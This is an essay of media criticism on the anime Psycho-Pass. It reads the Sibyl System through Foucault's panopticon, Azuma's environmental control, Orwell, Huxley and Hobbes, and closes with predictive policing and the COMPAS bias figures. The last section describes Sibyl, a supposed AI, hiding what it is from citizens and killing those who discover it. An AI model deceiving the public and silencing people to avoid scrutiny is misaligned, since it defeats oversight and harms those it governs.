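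Bentham, an English philosopher, designed the panopticon in the 1780s as a cheap prison. The cells form a ring around a central tower. Light from outside makes each prisoner visible from the tower, while blinds hide the guard. Prisoners never know whether anyone is watching, so they have to behave as if someone always is, even when the tower is empty. Foucault (1977), in *Discipline and Punish*, used the panopticon as a model of schools, factories, hospitals and armies. In his account, people learn the rules so thoroughly that they apply them to themselves, and the authorities rarely need to use force.

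Foucault introduces the prison with an older example, a town under quarantine for plague. The authorities fix each person in place and inspect them constantly, and anyone who moves risks death. Only officials, guards and the "crows" are on the streets. The crows are poor people who carry the sick and bury the dead, and the town can leave them to die. *Mindless happiness* compares Sibyl to the authority that sorts this town into sick and healthy. The crows are a good match for the Enforcers, who do the dirty work because their lives are valued less.

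Decent evidence supports the panopticon reading as well. Ekens thinks Sibyl's citizens do much of the watching themselves and readily inform on one another, so the government only has to appear omnipotent. Siddiqui observes that inspectors live in constant fear of a clouded Hue, while latent criminals are often more relaxed. Foucault's theory would predict this, since people with no clear record left to protect can stop policing themselves. Some of them go on to commit the crimes that Sibyl expected.

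Aparisi-França recalls that Foucault's book opens with the public execution of Robert-François Damiens, whom the French state tore apart for trying to kill the king, and then turns to the timetable of a Paris prison. Governments had stopped punishing people as a spectacle, and she thinks Sibyl hides its violence for the same reason, so that nobody can judge it. Sibyl's gun makes people explode, which seems closer to Damiens's execution than to the prison timetable, but drones keep the public away while it happens.

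### Control that needs no conscience

Alam objects that the panopticon doesn't explain how Sibyl reaches its decisions. The public believes that Sibyl has none of the prejudices of a guard in a tower. Alam prefers the theorist Matteo Pasquinelli's account, in which government by algorithm depends on recognising patterns and detecting anomalies. Such a system collects data on everyone, works out what is normal and picks out whoever deviates. Alam also notes that the franchise calls a now-redundant rival system "Panopticon", and suggests that the writers knew the idea had limits.

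This describes the street scanners well, but it doesn't easily explain Makishima, who is the greatest anomaly in the country and yet scans as perfectly healthy. Alam answers that Sibyl doesn't want to judge such people and tries to absorb them. Alam also concedes that anomaly detection can't fully explain Sibyl, because Sibyl kills people as kings used to.

The Japanese critic Hiroki Azuma offers a more basic challenge to Foucault, which *Mindless happiness* applies to the series. In essays from 2002 and 2003, Azuma built on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze to describe "environmental control power". Discipline works by getting people to absorb a rule, whereas environmental control arranges their surroundings so that it works whether or not they have absorbed one. A ticket barrier, for example, stops a passenger without a ticket whether he feels guilty, defiant or nothing at all. On this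 view, Sibyl can scan and sort people who have never thought about its rules, and it doesn't need them to watch themselves as Foucault's prisoners do.

Episode 11 contains both kinds of control. Akane's Dominator locks regardless of what she thinks of Makishima, which is Azuma's kind. No system controls the rifle he gives her, but she can't kill him with that either. *Mindless happiness* attributes this to her inability to disobey Sibyl, which would make it Foucault's kind. But she may just be a decent person with no practice at killing. In episode 16, Makishima lies unconscious at her feet and Kogami urges her to kill him, and she refuses again, this time deliberately.

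A killing in episode 14 is harder to classify. A man wearing one of Makishima's helmets beats a woman to death in a busy street while bystanders watch. Perhaps they rely on the scanners to recognise crimes, and the scanners have detected nothing. But Anime Quotes suggests that citizens who ignore brutality are being logical, since distress could make criminals of them too. If so, they are policing their own feelings as carefully as any prisoner in Bentham's panopticon. Sibyl probably needs this self-policing as well as the scanners, because it can sort people without their help but relies on them to keep themselves calm.

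In episode 21, Makishima says that the company of other people has become worthless because everyone is "domesticated to his own personal peace of mind, in his small prison cell". The separate cells are those of Bentham's panopticon, but its prisoners are not supposed to have much peace of mind, and "domesticated" is a word for animals. *Mindless happiness* therefore connects the speech with both Foucault and Azuma.

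Azuma's remedy is a right not to be connected to networks. Saiga has claimed part of this right by living in the mountains and using old-fashioned message boards on foreign servers that Sibyl overlooks. Makishima has had a version of it all his life, because no scanner has ever registered what he is. Kogami learns from Saiga that this left Makishima isolated from childhood, and Makishima may envy the people in the cells a little.

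## Fear or contentment: how commentators place Sibyl

Urobuchi has said more than once that the people of Sibyl's Japan are happy. In a 2012 interview that Nakamura translates, he said the series shows a world where people are "saved by the control and become happy", and denied that it critiques a controlled society. He added that such a world also produces distortions, which the detectives deal with. Motohiro told the same interviewer that the control is "not stressful but rather utopian", and elsewhere described the setting as a future Japan that combines Google with Disneyland.

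In a 2014 interview with *SF Magazine*, which *Mindless happiness* quotes, Urobuchi said that indirect thought control is everywhere in the series and that he had created a "world where peace is kept by not making people think". Clements quotes a similar remark in *Computer Says No*. Urobuchi says that nobody in this Japan regards knowledge as a source of happiness, so people who devote themselves to it become criminals or drop out of the career track. He calls the result "a utopia where people become happy by putting a lid on knowledge". Huxley's World State restricts science and Shakespeare for much the same reason.

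The script gives some reason to doubt that people have stopped thinking. In episode 17, Kogami cites *Risk Society*, in which the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that modern societies manufacture their own dangers. Kogami tells Akane that the government distributed the risks of depending on Sibyl so cleverly that nobody noticed. He then corrects himself, saying that people did notice but pretended they hadn't because they needed to stay sane. The citizens he describes have to work at their peace of mind, which makes it sound less secure than it does in Urobuchi's account.

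### Oryo's disease

Rikako Oryo, a student at a girls' boarding school called Oso Academy, gives the series' best speech against contentment. She kills classmates with Makishima's help and turns their bodies into sculptures. In her speech, she says that an epidemic of serenity, "the slow death we've wished upon ourselves", is leading innocent people to their deaths.

Holcombe explains in *The Horror of Serenity* that she has her father, Roichi Oryo, in mind. Before Sibyl, he painted broken female bodies, hoping that people who saw the cruelty in their own nature would learn to control it. When Sibyl began managing everyone's mental health, he welcomed the change and stopped painting. But he remained uneasy, and he used so much stress treatment that he developed Eustress Deficiency, an illness in which the brain deteriorates from lack of stimulation and the heart eventually stops. Holcombe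 compares this to the overuse of opioids. The treatment also resembles Huxley's soma, which John's mother takes continuously until it kills her. Oryo's death is good evidence that Sibyl can kill a person with comfort alone, since nobody threatened him or pointed a Dominator at him.

Oryo borrows her diagnosis from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard. In *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), he describes despair as a sickness in which a person fails to hold together the finite and infinite sides of the self. He thought that the ability to despair raises people above animals, and that many people who feel perfectly content are in despair without knowing it. Oryo says that someone who can't know despair can't know hope either. Kierkegaard's cure was faith, which people have to reach for themselves, while Oryo tries to cure others by shocking them. Holcombe finds some precedent for this shock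 in Kierkegaard, who thought that disasters such as earthquakes might bring people back to Christianity when theology had failed, though he didn't propose causing them. He also wanted adults to describe the crucifixion to children in detail.

Her other model is Shakespeare's *Titus Andronicus*. Two men rape Titus's daughter Lavinia, then cut out her tongue and cut off her hands so that she can't name them. Ekens thinks Oryo admires Lavinia for exposing them anyway, by writing in the sand with a stick in her mouth. Holcombe focuses more on the end of the play, where Titus kills his daughter because of her shame. One of Oryo's last victims, Yoshika Okubo, had a stepfather who was sexually harassing her. The distress was clouding her Hue, so Sibyl might have locked her up for what he did. Oryo quotes the play to Yoshika shortly before killing her, and if Oryo thought of the murder as a rescue,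 as Holcombe suggests she may have, she was playing the part of Titus.

Yoshika's case also complicates Oryo's theory. Oryo complains that the school is turning girls into serene "antiques" for rich men to marry, but Yoshika was hiding her unhappiness because a scanner might find it.

### Orwell, Huxley or neither

No character in the first season seems to mention Huxley. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction doesn't list him among the names the series mentions, and Ekens leaves him out of her guide to its books. The comparison with *Brave New World* therefore appears to be the commentators' own. Makishima does mention Orwell, but only to say that the city is less controlling than the society Orwell imagined.

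*Mindless happiness* likens Sibyl's assigned jobs to *Brave New World*, whose rulers achieve the same stability through genetic manipulation, and its scanners to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Both comparisons are fair, but they don't settle whether the jobs or the scanners keep people obedient. Cervelli explains the obedience through "presentism", the French historian François Hartog's term for life in an endless present, where people deal with the same problems repeatedly without solving them. Sibyl's citizens have no history to look back on and no different future to imagine, so they get on with their jobs. This is closer to Huxley than to Orwell, though Cervelli adds that the country is a utopia only for its contented citizens and a nightmare for latent criminals and Enforcers.

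Osmond (2017), in *Brave New Worlds*, likens Sibyl's society to Orwell's because people in both can commit a crime by thinking the wrong thing. He grants that most of Sibyl's citizens are "content, not fearful, but the threat's still there". He compares *Ghost in the Shell* to Huxley instead, because its mass-produced bodies and brains wear away people's selfhood without anyone threatening them. But the resemblance to thoughtcrime is weaker than it looks, because Sibyl measures how disturbed people are, not what they believe. The kidnapped woman in the first episode nearly dies even though she has no rebellious opinions. Akane's Hue stays clear even after she comes to despise Sibyl and tells it so, whereas Orwell's Party punishes Winston Smith for his dissent.

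Ekens also prefers the comparison with Orwell, but she thinks Sibyl's ultimate goal is for people to happily accept being ruled by a network of disembodied brains. She expects this to take a couple of generations of brainwashing. If she is right, the fear is partly a temporary measure, and Sibyl is trying to do to a whole country what the Party does to Winston, who ends the novel loving Big Brother. Clements takes a gloomier view and, after quoting Urobuchi on utopia, calls the result a "paranoid and fearful dystopia".

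According to Siddiqui's summary of his 2018 chapter on the series, Daniel Hourigan doubts that it depicts a traditional dystopia. Sibyl's citizens have many of the freedoms of a liberal consumer society, and on the surface they live happy lives. This is a good reason to doubt the comparison with Orwell, but it hardly shows that the society isn't a dystopia, since Huxley's citizens are happy consumers too.

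Hamrouni is more suspicious of the happiness, which he calls mandatory, and he casts both Big Brother and Sibyl as Grand Inquisitors. He also discusses the critic Erika Gottlieb, who traces a scene found in many dystopias back to Dostoevsky. In this scene, a ruler puts a lone dissident on trial while the masses submit, as in Mond's conversation with John and O'Brien's interrogation of Winston. *Psycho-Pass* has two such scenes, but in both Sibyl wants something from the dissident, whereas O'Brien never needs Winston's help. Sibyl offers Makishima a job and later bargains with Akane for her help.

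The series itself raises the doubt that happiness may not be real if Sibyl makes it mandatory. In the episode "Where Justice Lies", which Sanchez analyses closely, Akane has just learned what Sibyl is. She imagines her dead friend Yuki asking whether the happiness in her life was real. Akane answers that Yuki could have become happy and could have looked for the answer at any time. The reply is careful, because "could have become" admits that Yuki perhaps wasn't happy yet. But Akane also tells an imaginary Makishima that he has no right to judge the value of a happiness he has never felt. This is a reasonable objection to him and to any commentator who is sure that the citizens are deceived about their own feelings.

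The commentators in this dispute all compare a Japanese series with two English novels. The criminologist Mark Wood, quoted by Holcombe, has warned that Western theory may miss what is specific to Japan. Cervelli thinks it Orientalist to treat Japan as exempt from Western theory, but he also supplies the most useful Japanese comparison. By 1911 Japan had a special police force for suppressing radicals, the so-called thought police, and in 1925 a Peace Preservation Law restricted political speech and association. On 15 March 1928 the authorities arrested about 1,600 suspected communists. During the war, the government also promoted comics about a cheerful family called the Yamatos, which made neighbourhood associations, the smallest units of wartime mobilisation, look like part of ordinary, friendly life. Because the Japanese state had both arrested people for their ideas and made obedience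 look cosy, a writer in Tokyo could have thought of combining the two without Orwell or Huxley.

### Who is calm and who is afraid

Sanchez makes the fullest case that Sibyl rules by fear. She argues that the system teaches people to fear latent criminals and to fear becoming one, because anyone who crosses the limit loses everything. The violence of the Dominator adds to this fear. She also notes that fear itself can push people over the limit, which she says only confirms the system's effectiveness.

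That may be true of one frightened person, but not of a whole city. Orwell's Party can terrify all its members and the telescreens will still work. If Sibyl's citizens were as frightened as Winston, the scanners would classify most of them as criminals, leaving too few people to run the city. Sibyl needs most people to be calm, so it can use only a fear mild enough for them to push out of their minds, which is roughly what Kogami describes.

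The stronger fear affects particular people. Inspectors such as Nobuchika Ginoza, Akane's senior colleague, struggle every day to keep their readings down. Yoshika was in danger because somebody else had hurt her. Homeless people live in derelict buildings that the scanners don't cover, and Nakamura observes that the series shows such places as dangerous and uncared for, with little sense of freedom. By contrast, Akane's friends meet at an outdoor café and complain about work.

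These groups depend on each other. The Enforcers do work that would ruin the calm of the people at the café, and the cells show everyone else what they have to lose. Sanchez compares the arrangement to Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973), in which a whole city's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a basement. All the citizens know about the child, and most accept the bargain, but a few leave. Kagari, whom Sibyl isolated at the age of five, could almost be that child. The comparison works less well for the secret of the brains, which Sibyl's citizens have had no chance to accept or reject. Le Guin's story also presents the bargain as a fact, whereas in *Psycho-Pass* the ruler claims that the suffering is necessary.

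Makishima's helmets come close to testing whether people would still obey if the punishments stopped. People with grudges began robbing and killing almost at once, which seems to count against the contentment reading. But the helmets also took away everyone else's protection. The crowds who fought back were terrified because Sibyl had promised to keep them safe and no longer could.

So the majority seem to obey mainly because they feel safe, and neither Orwell nor Huxley describes this very well. Siddiqui's comparison with Thomas Hobbes fits better. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people should submit to a sovereign to escape the violence of life without one, and the wars outside Japan support his argument. Siddiqui adds that Sibyl's peace is always shaky, which gives Sibyl a permanent reason to stay in power. Nakamura uses the series to argue against Ken Booth, a theorist of international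 relations who wrote in 1991 that only emancipation produces true security. Sibyl's citizens gained a great deal of security by letting Sibyl manage them.

### Akane leaves Sibyl running

In episode 22, Kogami asks Akane why she respects a law that can neither judge a criminal nor protect people. She says that people protect the law, not the other way around. She describes the law as the accumulated feelings of everyone who has hated evil and looked for a better way to live. Kogami answers that if everyone felt like that, Sibyl would probably disappear.

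Later she confronts Sibyl itself and admits that society can't hold together without it at present. Sibyl says it trusts her judgement because she respects the law. She replies that the worst insult to the law is to make and enforce laws that don't deserve protection. She tells Sibyl that it has no future and that somebody will come one day to turn off the power in that room, but afterwards she goes back to work for it.

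Akane puts up with Sibyl because she has decided that the alternatives are worse. She is neither afraid of it nor content with it. Sanchez describes her as weighing two parts of utilitarian ethics that psychologists distinguish: impartial concern for everyone's welfare, and willingness to harm some people for the good of the rest. Sibyl uses the first to excuse the second. It tells her that the good its members have done since joining makes up for the crimes they committed before. Akane rejects this argument and refuses to kill anyone herself, but she accepts Sibyl's point that many people would suffer if it stopped operating.

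*Mindless happiness* praises Akane's choice. It places her between Makishima, who wants to destroy the system, and the citizens who have surrendered to it, and connects her with the philosopher Ernst Bloch's "concrete utopia", a hope that works towards an achievable future. Sanchez is much harder on Akane, who stays in Omelas while Kogami walks away. She says that Akane is protecting the comfortable life she has always known, that the latent criminals in their cells get nothing from it, and that Akane leaves it to someone else to turn Sibyl off.

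Sanchez also suggests that Akane's Hue stays clear because she is no threat to Sibyl. This can't be why, since Makishima is the greatest threat Sibyl faces and his reading is perfect. Sanchez is right about who suffers because of Akane's patience, but her case is weaker on what Akane should have done instead. Turning off the power that day would have left the country with no working police, hardly anyone trained in criminology, and a population that had rioted the last time the scanners failed.

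Sibyl created most of that helplessness when it closed the universities and banned history. The Cyprus experiment that Mond cites proves little for the same reason, since the World State had made the Alphas dependent before testing them. The country's dependence on Sibyl is therefore a reason to dismantle the system slowly, but it doesn't show that Sibyl governs well. Akane's choice is defensible if she uses the time to make people less dependent. Her results in the sequels are mixed. In the second season she helps force Sibyl to accept being judged, but in the 2015 film Sibyl expands into Southeast Asia, and Sanchez thinks it uses Akane's demand for democracy there to its own advantage.

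### From tyranny to prediction

Wood's article "Algorithmic Tyranny", published online in 2018, moved the discussion away from both novels. He used the series to imagine a society where algorithms make nearly all the classifications and crime has become a kind of data. Siddiqui explains that Wood builds on John Cheney-Lippold's idea of "measurable types", data-defined categories that limit who a person can be. "Latent criminal" is one such category, since the label depends little on what a person has done.

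In a 2026 article, Siddiqui asks what happens to law in such a society. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that lawyers use "law" to mean a prediction of what the courts will do. William MacNeil, writing about the film *Minority Report*, argued that precrime goes further, because it predicts the facts themselves and doesn't need courts. Sibyl extends this to everyone, and in the 2023 film *Psycho-Pass: Providence* it acquires a "Conflict Coefficient" for judging whole communities. Siddiqui also points out that people sometimes improve a law by breaking it, which they can't do if the law enforces itself before they act.

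The article connects Sibyl with predictive policing, in which police use data to forecast crimes. One common objection is that arrest records reflect where police looked as well as where crimes happened, so a forecast can help produce the evidence that confirms it. In a simple case from the first episode, the kidnapper decides he may as well commit the crime because Sibyl has already judged him.

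Lee (2025) reports in *Is Justice Just Data?* that COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, rated as high-risk 45 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Its predictions of violent crime were right only about a fifth of the time. Its workings were a trade secret, but in 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it if they knew its limits and did not rely on it alone. Lee also cites a study which found that in Oakland the policing program PredPol would have targeted Black residents for drug offences at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

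Lee concludes that people obey opaque systems like these out of fear and without respect. That is doubtful for Sibyl, whose citizens mostly trust it. The comparison with COMPAS is also loose, because COMPAS gives a judge a prediction based on a person's record and background, while Sibyl reads the person's mind directly and involves no judge. Lee says that the European Union's AI Act treats predictive policing and social scoring as high-risk, but the Act bans social scoring. It also bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, which is close to how the Crime Coefficient works.

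### People inside the machine

Lee calls Sibyl an AI, as its citizens would. Siddiqui more carefully concedes that a network of human brains may not be an artificial intelligence in the usual sense, but argues that Sibyl still qualifies because nobody agrees on a definition and Sibyl makes its own decisions and improves itself. However, the article also lists the ability to work without human intervention as a core feature of AI, which is a strange ability to attribute to a committee of human beings. Sanchez better describes Sibyl as a group of humans who have deluded themselves into believing that they are an infallible machine.

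The human brains inside Sibyl undermine one version of the algorithmic reading, that its main fault is replacing human judgement with calculation. If that were so, putting human beings inside it should have helped, but they use their judgement to kill Kagari and hide what they are. The brains strengthen another version, because they are still making the kind of human decisions that Lee argues a supposedly objective score conceals, such as what to measure and where to set the threshold.

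They also have a good reason to hide. Citizens stay calm because they believe a machine assigns their number, and they would never accept it from a group of murderers. Sibyl therefore saves its worst violence for people who discover the truth. Choe and Kagari die within minutes of seeing the brains. Akane survives because Sibyl has a use for her, and she keeps the secret.
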